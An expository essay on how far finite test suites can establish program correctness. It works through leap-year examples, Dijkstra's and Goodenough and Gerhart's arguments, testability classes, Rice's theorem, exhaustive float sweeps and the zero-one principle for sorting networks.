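# How far testing can establish that a program is correct, and where formal constraints are needed

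## Programs, specifications and tests

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the results. Programmers usually collect a program's tests in a test suite and run the whole suite after each change. The suite is finite and usually includes only a tiny fraction of the inputs the program may receive in use, whereas correctness is a claim about all of them. Computer scientists have disagreed since the 1960s about how far testing can establish correctness. The question has become more pressing as AI agents write more code, often by revising it until the tests pass.

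It helps to treat a program as a mathematical function, a rule that assigns an output to each input. The program's input domain is the set of all inputs it may receive. This set is often larger than it looks, because it includes anything that can change the program's behaviour. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, count configuration settings, database contents, device states and sensor readings among the things that can affect a test. Timing is also part of the input when it affects behaviour. If a program gives two different answers to what seems the same question, the stored data or the order of events probably differed between the runs, and a full description of the input would include that difference.

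### A specification for leap years

A specification defines which outputs are acceptable for each input. Some tasks have several acceptable outputs, as when a route planner finds two equally short routes. A simpler case is a function with exactly one correct output per input, such as one that takes a year and returns "leap" or "common".

In Britain the specification for that function is a statute. Section 2 of the *Calendar (New Style) Act 1750* names 1800, 1900, 2100, 2200 and 2300 as common years of 365 days, and 2000, 2400 and 2800 as leap years of 366. It also contains the general rule: hundredth years are common except every fourth one, counting from 2000, and all other years keep the old four-year cycle. As a formula:

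> *y* is a leap year if and only if (4 divides *y* and 100 does not) or 400 divides *y*.

The statute's prose is an informal specification, and the formula is a formal one, precise enough for a machine to evaluate. Somebody has to translate the prose into the formula. If they leave out the statute's last clause, a program can agree with the formula on every input and still get the year 2000 wrong.

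The specification must also define the input domain. The *Calendar (New Style) Act 1750* made 14 September the day after 2 September 1752. Before that change, every fourth year in Britain was a leap year, so 1700 had 366 days there, although the formula makes it a common year. A program that returns "common" for 1700 is therefore faulty only if it was meant to handle that year. The domain here is the whole numbers from 1753 upward.

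A program is correct with respect to a specification when its output is acceptable for every input in the domain. Computer scientists call a program partially correct if every answer it returns is acceptable, and totally correct if it also always returns an answer. Suppose a leap-year function repeatedly subtracts 400 from the year until it reaches exactly zero, and then returns "leap". For 2000 it stops after five subtractions with the right answer. For 2023 it goes from 23 to −377 and, given numbers of unlimited size, continues forever. The function is partially correct because it never returns a wrong answer, but for 399 years in every 400 it returns no answer at all. A tester who waits ten minutes for the answer to 2023 learns only that the program runs for more than ten minutes. In practice, testers set a time limit and count any longer run as a failure.

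### Test suites and oracles

A test consists of an input and an oracle, which is the testers' term for a way of judging the output. Barr and colleagues trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978. In a later passage, reproduced on the software testing site DevelopSense, Howden counted tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal requirements documents as oracles. The years named in the calendar statute are a small table of this sort. Most often the oracle is the expected answer, which the programmer writes next to the input.

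An oracle can give no verdict on some inputs, and its verdicts can be wrong. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner describes an oracle as a tool that helps a tester decide whether the program passed but sometimes points to the wrong decision.

Three tests look reasonable for the leap-year function: 2023 should be common, 2024 should be leap, and 1900, as a century year, should be common. A programmer might arrive at them through test-driven development, writing a failing test first and then the code that makes it pass. In Kent Beck's *Canon TDD*, the programmer lists the scenarios to cover, turns exactly one of them into a runnable test, and changes the code until that test and all earlier ones pass, adding scenarios to the list as they come to mind. The programmer then optionally tidies the design and repeats the process with the next scenario until the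 list is empty.

For the three years, the programmer might start with a function that returns "common" for every year, which passes the test for 2023. The test for 2024 then fails, so the programmer changes the rule to "leap if divisible by 4". That rule fails on 1900, so the programmer changes it to "leap if divisible by 4 but not by 100". All three tests now pass and the list is empty.

| Year | Right answer | Always "common" | Divisible by 4 | Divisible by 4, not by 100 |
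|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | common | common | common | common |
| 2024 | leap | common | leap | leap |
| 1900 | common | common | leap | common |
| 2000 (no test) | leap | common | leap | **common** |

The finished function is wrong for 2000, 2400 and every later year divisible by 400. Beck's procedure allows a fourth test if the programmer thinks of one. According to *What is TDD*, from the online course TDD MOOC, Beck stopped when he could think of no further test, and that point depends on the programmer's imagination as much as on the function.

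Hill-climbing against a test suite is a looser procedure in which a person or program repeatedly changes the code and keeps the changes that make more tests pass. In the table, the function that always returns "common" passes two of the three tests. "Divisible by 4" also passes two, since it gets 2024 right but 1900 wrong, so a procedure that keeps only improvements would discard it, even though it is right far more often. The last version passes all three, so no further change can raise the score, and no test detects its fault.

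### One failure and many passes

The leap-year function is correct only if it gives the right answer for every year in its domain. One failing test is enough to show that it is incorrect, assuming the oracle is right, but a passing test shows only that it is right for the year tested.

Adding tests does not by itself remove the difficulty. With the year 2000 added to the suite, the rule "divisible by 4, except 1900" passes all four tests but fails on 2100. Whenever a suite omits even one input, a program that is wrong only on that input passes every test. Much of the case for testing rests on the fact that nobody would write most of these programs. That is a fact about programmers' habits, which the test results do not establish.

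The best-known statement of the asymmetry comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970), who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" He drew this conclusion from a calculation about a computer at his university, which had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, would have taken more than 10,000 years at some tens of microseconds each. The machine would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed every product to be right. Testers who treated the circuit as a black box, without examining its inside, could only check a sample and might miss whole classes of critical cases.

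Whether "never" holds therefore depends on the number of possible inputs. In *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra considered giving a black box every possible input and checking each output, but dismissed this as "absolutely out of the question" for the mechanisms he had in mind. Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that if a function has finitely many inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. A leap-year function that accepts only the years 1753 to 9999 has 8,247 inputs, and a computer can run them all in well under a second. If every output matches a known right answer, the function has no bugs. Faster hardware and more processors make it feasible to test larger sets of inputs. At a billion multiplications a second, one processor would finish Dijkstra's 2<sup>54</sup> cases in about seven months, and a thousand processors would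 finish them in about five hours.

Dijkstra used a shorter version of the remark at a NATO conference in Rome in October 1969, which PrivacyTools' *Edsger W. Dijkstra* lists as possibly its earliest documented use. Another participant, Alan Perlis, had argued that a number of test cases, properly studied, would exhaust the testing problem, and that the hard part was isolating the right ones. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Dijkstra proposed examining the program's structure, which can justify the conclusion that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. Where such reasoning succeeds, it yields a complete test suite, one that only correct programs pass, within a stated class of possible programs. Dijkstra put more trust in the reasoning than in the tests, and in *The Humble Programmer* (1972) he advised letting the program and its correctness proof "grow hand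 in hand".

### The two errors of a check

Test suites, compilers and proof tools can all check programs. Any check that accepts some programs and rejects the rest can err by accepting a program that violates the property in question or by rejecting one that satisfies it. In *Soundness and Completeness*, Bertrand Meyer calls the first error a missed violation and the second a false alarm. A sound check never misses a violation, and a complete check, in Meyer's sense, never raises a false alarm.

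Soundness or completeness is easy to achieve alone, since a check that rejects every program is sound and one that accepts every program is complete. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows that no check can have both for most interesting properties of what programs do if it must give a verdict on every program in a realistic language. A tool can still reach the right verdict on large classes of programs, as Meyer points out for the question of whether a program halts. When a tool can't have both, Meyer generally prefers false alarms to missed violations, but warns that programmers soon abandon a tool that raises too many false alarms.

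Others use the words the opposite way round. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) calls a tool complete if it finds all violations and sound if it raises no false alarms. Smaragdakis (2016) observes that a sound static analysis, which examines program text, typically means one that catches all bugs, while a sound dynamic analysis, which observes running programs, means one that warns only of true bugs. The phrase "complete test suite" is also confusing, because it refers to a suite that only correct programs pass, which is sound by Meyer's definition.

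The main risk with an ordinary test suite is that it accepts a wrong program, as the three leap-year tests do. It rejects a correct program only when the oracle or something else in the set-up is wrong. Suppose a tester remembers the hundred-year exception but forgets the four-hundred-year one, and writes a test that expects 2000 to be a common year. The correct function fails this test and the faulty one passes, so a single mistake in the oracle causes both kinds of error.

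A type checker is a compiler stage that rejects programs that may apply an operation to the wrong kind of data, such as dividing a piece of text by four. Course notes from the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca's *Types and Programing Languages* (2025) give Benjamin Pierce's definition of a type system as a method for "proving the absence" of certain program behaviours. A sound type checker can therefore do what Dijkstra said testing a sample of inputs could not, but only for those behaviours. It also rejects some correct programs. For example, a correct leap-year function might have an extra branch that returns a piece of text for any year that leaves a remainder of five when divided by four. No such year exists, so the branch never runs, but a typical type checker will still reject the function because the branch returns the wrong kind of value. The same checker will accept the incorrect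 rule "divisible by 4 but not by 100" because it checks how the function handles kinds of data, not whether its answers match the calendar.

Formal verification is a machine-checked argument that a program meets a formal specification on every input. The property it checks can be the leap-year rule itself. A correct program may still fail verification because nobody has found a proof that the tool accepts. Verification can also pass an incorrect program if the specification is mistaken or if the trusted base, meaning the tools, axioms and unverified code that must be right for the guarantee to hold, has a fault. In 1977 Donald Knuth warned about some of his own code, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it" (reproduced in University of Washington lecture slides, 2014).

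In reply to Dijkstra's remark, Ron Jeffries, who defends test-driven development, argues that nothing gives complete certainty, not even formal proof, and that inspection, proof and testing can each reduce errors to any desired level, given enough effort. The first claim is right, but the second is doubtful for sampling alone. Dijkstra's university could not have run enough trial multiplications to show that the multiplier was correct, because its faults might have lain anywhere among 2<sup>54</sup> cases. A mistake that survives a machine-checked proof, however, must be in the specification or the trusted base, which people can inspect.

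## When a finite set of tests proves correctness

In 1975, Goodenough and Gerhart proved in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* that a properly chosen set of tests can demonstrate that a program contains no errors. This seems to contradict Dijkstra's remark of five years earlier. The proof takes a few lines, and they did not present the result as deep. The theorem is useful because it identifies what a tester must know, besides the test results, to conclude from passing tests that a program is correct.

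### Reliable and valid criteria

Goodenough and Gerhart start with a program, its input domain *D*, and a condition OK(*d*), which holds when the program's output for the input *d* is acceptable. A test, in their usage, is a set *T* of inputs taken from *D*. It is an ideal test if passing it guarantees correctness:

> If OK(*t*) holds for every *t* in *T*, then OK(*d*) holds for every *d* in *D*.

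The whole input domain is always an ideal test, but this doesn't help testers choose a smaller one. Goodenough and Gerhart therefore studied the criteria by which testers select inputs, such as "include at least one century year". Many different sets of inputs can satisfy one criterion. A criterion is reliable for a program if the program either passes all the sets that satisfy it or fails all of them. It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, the program fails at least one of those sets.

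The theorem is that if a criterion is both reliable and valid for a program, and the program passes one test set that satisfies the criterion, the program is correct. If the program were wrong for some input, it would fail at least one set that satisfies the criterion, because the criterion is valid. It would then fail every such set, because the criterion is reliable. But it passed one, so it is correct for every input.

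A leap-year function that tests whether a year is "divisible by 4 but not by 100" is wrong only for multiples of 400. This example shows how the two properties differ.

| Criterion | Sets that expose the fault | Reliable | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years, none divisible by 100 | none | yes | no |
| Any three years | those with a multiple of 400 | no | yes |
| Three years, at least one divisible by 400 | all | yes | yes |

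Goodenough and Gerhart also considered a criterion that selects no inputs. It is reliable because only the empty set satisfies it, and every program passes the empty set. It is valid only if the program has no errors, so proving it valid is the same as proving the program correct. If instead every input belongs to at least one set that satisfies the criterion, the criterion is automatically valid, and only its reliability remains to be proved.

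A criterion that requires tests to run every statement or every path of a program is usually not reliable. If a programmer writes *W* × *W* instead of *W* + *W*, a test with *W* equal to 2 runs the faulty statement and still gets the right answer. If the programmer has forgotten a case, the program contains no path for it, so tests can follow every existing path and miss the error. The faulty leap-year function has no clause for multiples of 400, so the tests for 2023, 2024 and 1900 run all of its code without revealing the error.

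*Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (Weyuker and Ostrand, 1980) raised an objection to the theory, which Zhu, Hall and May summarise in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*: for any given program, every criterion is either reliable or valid. This follows from the definitions. If a criterion is not valid, the program is incorrect, yet every test set that satisfies the criterion passes. Because the sets all give the same result, the criterion is reliable. The first criterion in the table is reliable for this reason, so its reliability does not help show that a program is correct.

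Both properties also depend on which errors the program has. The tester doesn't know these errors, and correcting one can change whether the properties hold. The criterion "three years, at least one divisible by 4 but not by 100" is reliable and valid for the function that always returns "common", since every such set fails. Once the programmer changes the function to "divisible by 4 but not by 100", some of these sets pass and others fail, so the criterion is no longer reliable. A tester who relied on the theorem would have to establish both properties again after each revision.

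Weyuker and Ostrand proposed dividing the input domain into parts. As *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing* (Bougé, 1985) describes the idea, each part should be uniform with respect to correctness, meaning that if the program is right for one input in the part, it is right for all of them. One test per part is then enough, but uniformity is an assumption about the program that the tests cannot confirm.

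In *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, Howden (1976) proved that no algorithm can choose a reliable finite set of tests for every program. He called a set reliable if it exposes an error whenever the program has one. Every program has such a set, because one failing input is enough for an incorrect program and the empty set is enough for a correct one. But choosing between them requires knowing whether the program is correct.

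No algorithm can choose a reliable set of tests for every program. A leap-year function built around any other program *M* shows why. Given a year *y*, the function runs *M* for up to *y* steps. If *M* stops within those steps, the function returns the wrong answer for *y*, and otherwise it returns the right one. The function always returns an answer, and it is correct for all years from 1753 upward exactly when *M* never stops. If an algorithm could choose reliable tests for every program, running the tests it chose for this function would show whether *M* ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

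### Hypotheses, tests and an oracle

If no general method can find the right tests, testers must bring some knowledge of the program with them. Bougé gives the logical reason: a conclusion about infinitely many inputs does not follow from finitely many results without a prior hypothesis that itself covers infinitely many inputs. Bernot, in *Testing Against Formal Specifications*, made such hypotheses part of the definition of a test. A testing context, in his terms, has three components: a set of hypotheses about the program, a set of tests, and an oracle that can judge each of them. The aim is to choose the three so that

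> hypotheses + success of the tests ⇔ correctness.

For this equivalence to hold, every correct program must satisfy the hypotheses and pass the tests, and every program that does both must be correct. If an incorrect program passes the tests and the oracle judged it properly, at least one hypothesis was false.

The table below applies this to a leap-year function that always returns either "leap" or "common" for years from 1753 onward. The four groups in the table's third row are years not divisible by 4, those divisible by 4 but not by 100, those divisible by 100 but not by 400, and those divisible by 400.

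| Hypothesis about the function | Functions that satisfy it | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the above | infinitely many | every year |
| Its answers repeat every 400 years | 2<sup>400</sup> | 400 |
| In each of the four groups, it is right for every year or for none | 16 | 4 |
| It is always "common", "divisible by 4", "divisible by 4, not by 100", or the correct rule | 4 | 2 (1900 and 2000) |
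| It is correct | 1 | 0 |

Each hypothesis is stronger than the one above it, so fewer functions satisfy it. Tests only need to exclude the wrong functions that the hypothesis allows. When testers adopt a stronger hypothesis, their old suite still excludes all of these, but they may be able to drop some tests because the hypothesis already rules out the wrong functions those tests would catch.

The first and last rows are the two extremes that Bernot describes. Exhaustive testing needs only minimal hypotheses, such as that the program offers the operations named in the specification and accepts no inputs that the specification cannot express. It is practical only if the set of tests is finite and the oracle can judge them all. At the other extreme, which Bernot calls the "lazy example", the hypothesis is that the program is correct, and the test set is empty. This satisfies the equivalence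 perfectly. The hypothesis may even be sensible when a trusted tool has generated the program from its specification, although Bernot recommends trying to prove it. Proofs need hypotheses too, and he remarks that more than half of the factorial programs that people have "proved" accept negative numbers and then run forever.

Most practical testing falls between the extremes, as in Bernot's main example, a function that inserts a number into a sorted list. One of its rules is that if the new number is larger than the first number in the list, the function leaves the first number in place and inserts the new one into the rest. The rule covers lists of every length and numbers of every size. Bernot reduces it to finitely many tests with two kinds of hypothesis. Under a regularity hypothesis, a rule that holds for all lists up to a certain complexity holds for all lists. At the limit he chooses,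 this leaves seven forms of list to test. Under a uniformity hypothesis, a rule that holds for one choice of numbers in a group holds for the whole group. With up to four numbers involved, the natural groups are the 24 possible orders of four different numbers, and the tester tries one example of each.

Bernot concedes that such hypotheses are strong and may seem unreasonable. He argues that testers already rely on them without writing them down, and that testing is meant to find counterexamples rather than to prove correctness. This is a fair account of practice, but it means that a conclusion of correctness is justified only if the hypotheses hold. A tester who assumed uniformity within the four groups of years, and tested only 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000, would declare the faulty rule "divisible by 4, except 1900" correct.

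Sometimes a programmer can establish a hypothesis by reading the code. If the leap-year function begins by replacing the year with its remainder after division by 400, and never uses the original number again, its answers must repeat every 400 years. Four hundred consecutive years then make a complete suite, and passing it proves the function correct. Goodenough and Gerhart write that "in some cases, a test is a proof of correctness". Bougé describes testing as a special kind of proof, which consists of showing that the chosen tests suffice and running them.

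### A program that is wrong for one untested input

The first row of the table is the general case, and there a short argument shows that no suite short of every input can be complete. Let *f* be a correct program and *T* any set of tests that omits at least one input. Call one of the omitted inputs *u*, and define a second program *g*:

> *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x* other than *u*; *g*(*u*) is an unacceptable output.

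If *f* is a program, so is *g*, because adding one conditional statement to *f* produces *g*. The program *g* gives the same answers as *f* on every test in *T*, so it passes even though it is incorrect. The suite *T* is therefore not complete for any class that contains both programs.

The argument holds only if an input *u* is untested, some output would be unacceptable for *u*, and *g* is one of the programs the tester might be facing. Exhaustive testing would remove the first condition, and the second fails only where every output is acceptable, so that no error is possible. A suite that omits inputs can therefore be complete only if the tester has grounds to exclude such a *g* for every omitted input at which an error is possible.

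*A General Testability Theory* (Rodríguez, Llana and Rabanal, 2013) proves a general version of this result and applies it to programs that read a line of text, print a line of text and always stop. If the programs can be any length, no finite test suite is complete, because for every possible line, some program goes wrong only on that line.

If a program's length is limited, a finite set of tests can in principle prove it correct. Only finitely many programs have fewer than, say, a thousand characters. Whenever the class of possible programs is finite, and each incorrect program differs visibly from each correct one on some input, a tester can take one such input for each pair to form a complete test suite. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976), a technical report from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, proves that finitely many tests can settle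 whether two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite set. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the size of that set, but some cases can require far more. To confirm a correct leap-year function against a thousand variants, each wrong for a different single year, a tester needs a thousand tests.

The class of possible programs can also be infinite. Rodríguez and colleagues give the example of functions on whole numbers that are either strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, where the specification requires an increasing one. There are infinitely many functions of both kinds, but a tester can tell which kind a function is by running it on 3 and on 5 and checking whether the second output is larger. These two tests don't identify the function, but a complete suite only has to separate the correct programs from the incorrect ones.

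### Five classes of testability

Some restrictions on the possible programs help more than others. Rodríguez and colleagues sort testing problems into five classes by the size of the smallest complete suite. Their requirement for a complete suite is slightly stronger than the one used so far, because the outputs must let the tester reach a verdict on incorrect programs as well as correct ones. Each class includes the ones before it, and each example below is listed under the first class that contains it.

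| Class | Complete suite | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Finite | A machine with at most *n* internal states |
| II | Infinite, but finite suites can come as close to complete as desired | The same kind of machine with no limit on its states |
| III | Infinite, but testers could list the tests one after another | A machine that may have a single fault after a sequence of any length |
| IV | Infinite, with too many tests to list | A machine that may be faulty at one exact instant |
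| V | None | A machine that may hide its fault on every run |

Most of these examples are finite-state machines, devices that respond to each input signal by producing an output signal and moving to one of finitely many internal states. A machine in the first class is deterministic, so it always responds the same way to the same sequence of signals. If it has at most *n* states, and testers can reset it before each test, all sequences of up to 2*n* + 1 signals form a complete suite.

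Without the limit on states, any finite suite can miss a fault that appears only after a sequence longer than those it tests, though finite suites can still exclude most wrong machines. Rodríguez and colleagues consider machines with two input signals and two output signals, one of which is correct. They arrange the possible machines in ever larger finite collections and calculate what share of the wrong ones the tests expose. The two sequences of one signal expose more than 75 per cent, the four sequences of two signals more than 98 per cent, and the eight sequences of three signals more than 99.99 per cent. These figures give every machine in a collection equal weight, but programmers tend to produce machines that are nearly right, so the figures do not measure the chance of catching a real programmer's mistake.

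In the third class, the only possible machines are the correct one and an infinite series of variants, each of which first goes wrong after a particular number of *a* signals followed by a *b*. A single test can expose at most one variant, so a thousand tests rule out at most a thousand of them. This class has fewer possible machines than the second, but tests make less progress because it excludes all the machines that are obviously wrong. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that the difficulty depends on how narrow the border is between correct and incorrect programs, not on how many incorrect ones there are.

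In the fourth class, a machine's response depends on when a signal arrives, and a fault may be confined to a single instant. Even an infinite list of tests could not cover every instant in a continuous stretch of time. If every fault lasts for some interval, however short, it is enough to test at every time that can be written as a fraction, and an infinite list can include all of those times. Rodríguez and colleagues doubt that the fourth class has practical importance, since no tester can deliver a signal at a mathematically exact time.

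The fifth class includes systems that no number of tests can prove correct. Suppose a correct machine always answers *b* to the signal *a*, while a faulty one may answer either *b* or *c*. A single *c* would prove the machine faulty, but a faulty machine may answer *b* in every test, so a run of *b*s never proves the machine correct. Testers can avoid this problem by assuming that enough repetitions will show every possible response, but this is again a hypothesis about the machine.

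Programs that may run forever pose the reverse problem, because a test can show that a program stops on some input but not that it runs forever. Even a domain of one year can therefore fall into the fifth class, unless the specification sets a deadline.

### Testable and decidable

In these five classes the tester sees only inputs and outputs. An algorithm that also reads a program's text can sometimes decide correctness when no finite test suite is complete. One example is the class made up of the correct leap-year function and every version of it with one extra line of the form "if the year is *u*, return the opposite answer". No finite suite is complete for this class, but correctness within it is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always halts with the right answer. The algorithm only has to check for the extra line.

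Sometimes a finite complete suite exists but no algorithm can find it. An example is the task of distinguishing the correct leap-year function from the one that runs another program *M* for *y* steps. If *M* stops, testing any sufficiently late year distinguishes them. If *M* never stops, they give identical answers and no test is needed. Either way, a complete suite of at most one test exists, but an algorithm that found it for every *M* would again solve Turing's problem.

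Rice's theorem, published in 1953, generalises this obstacle. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it. Correctness with respect to a specification is such a property whenever some programs meet the specification and others do not.

For the leap-year specification, the proof is to take any program *M* and build a new program that first runs *M* and then applies the correct leap-year rule. The new program returns the right answer for every year if *M* stops, and never returns an answer if it doesn't. An algorithm that could decide whether any given program is a correct leap-year function could therefore decide whether any given *M* stops.

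The theorem rules out a single algorithm that decides correctness for all programs. People may still be able to establish whether a particular program is correct by testing it exhaustively, by running a complete test suite for a class it is known to belong to, or by writing a proof for that program. The theorem also does not apply to restricted classes, such as machines with at most *n* states, where a complete suite gives an algorithm for deciding correctness.

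Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Bergadano and Gunetti (1996) explain that if the specification is itself a program that can run, testing against it amounts to gathering proof or evidence that the two programs are equivalent. In 1982 Budd and Angluin considered a program *P* and a set of alternatives that the programmer might have written instead. In this setting, a set of tests is adequate if it distinguishes *P* from every alternative that is not equivalent to it. They proved that an algorithm for generating adequate tests exists if and only if an algorithm for deciding equivalence exists, and that in general neither exists.

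When every program always returns an answer and the list of alternatives is finite, an algorithm that decides equivalence can be used to generate adequate tests, and vice versa. To generate tests for *P*, we use the equivalence algorithm to compare *P* with each alternative. If the two are not equivalent, we try one input after another until their outputs differ, and add that input to the suite. The search must end because a difference exists. To decide whether *P* and *Q* are equivalent, we generate tests for *P* with *Q* as the only alternative, and run both programs on them. If their outputs agree on all the tests, they agree on every input.

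An algorithm can therefore generate complete suites only for classes of programs simple enough for an algorithm to compare. In *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, Chow notes that the general problem of finding a valid and reliable strategy has no solution, and he restricts it in this way to the parts of a program that a finite-state machine can model.

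## Input spaces that tests can cover completely

A function that writes the day of the month as an ordinal, such as "9th", has 31 possible inputs. If it chooses the suffix from the last digit alone, testing all 31 will expose the errors "11st", "12nd" and "13rd". For larger input spaces, the obstacle to testing every input is time. The table assumes one processor that makes 100 million calls a second.

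| Input | Possible values | Time to run them all |
|---|---|---|
| Two 8-bit numbers | 2<sup>16</sup> | under a millisecond |
| One 32-bit number | 2<sup>32</sup> | 43 seconds |
| Three 16-bit numbers | 2<sup>48</sup> | 33 days |
| Two 32-bit numbers, or one 64-bit number | 2<sup>64</sup> | 5,800 years |
| Three 32-bit numbers | 2<sup>96</sup> | 25 trillion years |

Ten thousand processors sharing the work would finish the 2<sup>64</sup> cases in about seven months, so that row can be tested completely with enough money, but no budget would be enough for the last row.

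### Every 32-bit number

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, or floats. A 32-bit float has about 4.3 billion possible patterns. The programmer Bruce Dawson proposed testing all of them in *There's Only Four Billion Floats—So Test Them All!* (2014), after reading a blog post about fast new functions for rounding numbers. The post presented the functions as correct, but its "ceil" function, which should round up to a whole number, gave wrong answers for many inputs, including 1. Dawson compared such a function with the standard library's version on every 32-bit pattern in about ninety seconds.

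One faulty way to compute ceil is to add 0.5 and round to the nearest whole number. Processors normally round a tie to the even neighbour, so 1 becomes 1.5 and then 2, when it should stay 1. Even numbers come out right, since 2 becomes 2.5 and then 2 again. The method also fails for very small positive numbers, because adding 0.5 to one of them gives exactly 0.5 after rounding, which then rounds to 0 instead of 1. This happens for every positive 32-bit float up to 2<sup>−25</sup>, which is about 856 million inputs, or a fifth of all 32-bit patterns. A tester who tried only 2, 2.3 and −1.5 would miss both errors, because the method gives the right answer for all three.

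Other faults affect far fewer inputs. A common way to round to the nearest whole number is to add 0.5 and drop the fraction. As Frama-C's *Harder than it looks* (2013) explains, 32-bit floats between 2<sup>23</sup> and 2<sup>24</sup> are 1 apart, so adding 0.5 to one of them gives a value halfway between two floats. That value rounds up half the time, so the method changes about 4 million whole numbers to the next one up. The method also fails on the largest float below 0.5, which it rounds to 1. A million random tests would have about one chance in 4,300 of including that float, whereas a full sweep always includes it.

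The time a sweep takes depends on the function and the oracle. The developers of the Rust programming language have a test that converts every 32-bit float to text and back. It takes about an hour, and they say in a code comment that the same test is infeasible for larger types. Nobody can write four billion expected answers by hand, so the oracle must be a program. For ceil, it can check that the result is a whole number, not below the input, and less than 1 above it. For a function such as sine, testers usually compare the result with that of a slower calculation that carries more digits.

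In *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025) ran every finite 32-bit input through each one-argument function in 13 mathematical libraries, so the largest error they report is the true maximum for the set-up they tested. They found that all the functions in LLVM's library and 30 in the GNU C library were correctly rounded, meaning that each result was the float nearest the exact answer. Some less common functions in other libraries had errors millions of times the gap between neighbouring floats.

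These sweeps held one input constant, the rounding mode. A program can set the processor to round results towards zero instead of to the nearest float. AMD's 32-bit hyperbolic tangent was correctly rounded for every input when rounding to nearest, but Gladman and colleagues found that when rounding towards zero it returns 1 for an input near 9.01, where the correct result is the next float below 1. They also warn that one library can give different results on different processors. A sweep therefore establishes correctness only for the rounding mode, compiled code and hardware that the testers used. Covering the four standard rounding modes would take about three minutes at the rate in the table.

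Developers now rely on such sweeps. *The CORE-MATH Project* reports an open-source library with a full set of correctly rounded 32-bit versions of the standard C functions. Anderson, Cornea and colleagues at Intel exhaustively validated their 32-bit functions of one argument in *Correctly Rounded Functions For Vector Applications* (2026). *RLIBM-32* (2021) also uses the complete set of inputs to design the function. For each input, its method calculates the interval of values that would round to the right answer. It then looks for a polynomial that satisfies a small sample of these constraints and checks the polynomial against all of them. Any constraints the polynomial violates guide the next attempt.

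### Hard cases for 64-bit numbers

The same developers need other arguments for correctness with 64-bit floats. Lee, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Ziv*, call exhaustive testing infeasible for formats of 64 bits or more. They checked three new functions on a billion random inputs, about one in 18 billion of the possible inputs. Gladman and colleagues use a more selective search, which splits the range of inputs in two, tries a million or more random inputs in each half, and continues with the intervals where it found the largest errors. They present the results only as lower bounds on the maximum error, since a larger error may lie in an interval the search abandoned.

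To cover every 64-bit input, mathematicians start with what makes rounding difficult. Suppose a table lists values to two decimal places, and a calculation gives 0.12499 with a possible error of 0.00002. The exact value may lie on either side of 0.125, so the entry could be 0.12 or 0.13, and only a more precise calculation can determine which. Nobody knows in advance how much precision the worst input will require. This problem is traditionally called the table maker's dilemma (*The table maker's quantum search*, 2026).

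*Worst Cases for Correct Rounding of the Elementary Functions in Double Precision* (Lefèvre and Muller, 2000) reports a four-year search for the 64-bit inputs whose exact results come closest to a rounding boundary. Such a search doesn't have to check every input, because the function is almost a straight line over a short interval, and a calculation with that line can show that no input in the interval has a result near a boundary.

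Suppose the search shows that no result lies within a distance *δ* of a boundary, apart from a few known exact cases. If a proof also shows that a program's error before the final rounding is always smaller than *δ*, the program rounds every result to the correct side. This bound on the error is the testing hypothesis.

The hard inputs are useful tests, but passing them is not enough without a proven error bound, because a typo in a table of constants might affect only inputs that are easy to round. Anderson and colleagues tested their two experimental 64-bit functions on an internal suite and on CORE-MATH's lists of hard cases. These tests are weaker evidence than their 32-bit sweeps, unless a proof of the error bound accompanies them. Slides from *Le projet CORE-MATH* (2022) list the computation of hard cases as part of the project's method, and leave open whether RLIBM's approach would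 scale to 64 bits.

### Polynomials and sorting networks

Some programs have a structure that makes a few tests sufficient even for an infinite domain. Suppose a function should return the sum of the first *n* squares, 1 + 4 + 9 + … + *n*², and its code consists of one formula:

> *n*(*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1) / 6

Reading the formula shows that it is a polynomial of degree 3, and algebra shows that the right answer is too. Their difference is a polynomial of degree at most 3, which is either zero everywhere or zero at no more than three points. So if the function passes four tests, returning 0, 1, 5 and 14 for *n* = 0, 1, 2 and 3, it is right for every *n*. In general, *d* + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree at most *d*. With *k* variables, each appearing to at most the power *d*, a grid of (*d* + 1)<sup>*k*</sup> points is enough.

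The testing hypothesis is that the function computes a polynomial of degree at most 3. If the degree can be 4, the function could contain the extra term *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3), which is zero in all four tests. For *n* = 4 the function would then return 54 instead of 30.

Computer arithmetic can also make the hypothesis false even when the formula is right. Many programs use 32-bit integers, which wrap round to negative values when a result is too large. At *n* = 1024 the product in the formula exceeds the limit of 2,147,483,647, so the function returns −357,389,482 instead of 358,438,400. The four tests still pass, but testing all 32-bit values of *n*, which takes 43 seconds, would reveal the fault.

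A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which compares the values on two wires and puts the smaller on the upper wire and the larger on the lower. With 16 wires, 16 different numbers can arrive in about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> orders. But a 16-wire network that sorts all 65,536 inputs made up of zeros and ones will sort every list of 16 values. This follows from the zero-one principle, which Donald Knuth presents in *The Art of Computer Programming*.

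To see why, suppose the network fails on some list, so that a larger value *b* comes out above a smaller value *a*. Replacing every value that is at most *a* with 0, and every other value with 1, never reverses the order of two values, so the comparators can move the zeros and ones exactly as they moved the originals. A 1 then comes out above a 0, so the network also fails on one of the 65,536 inputs.

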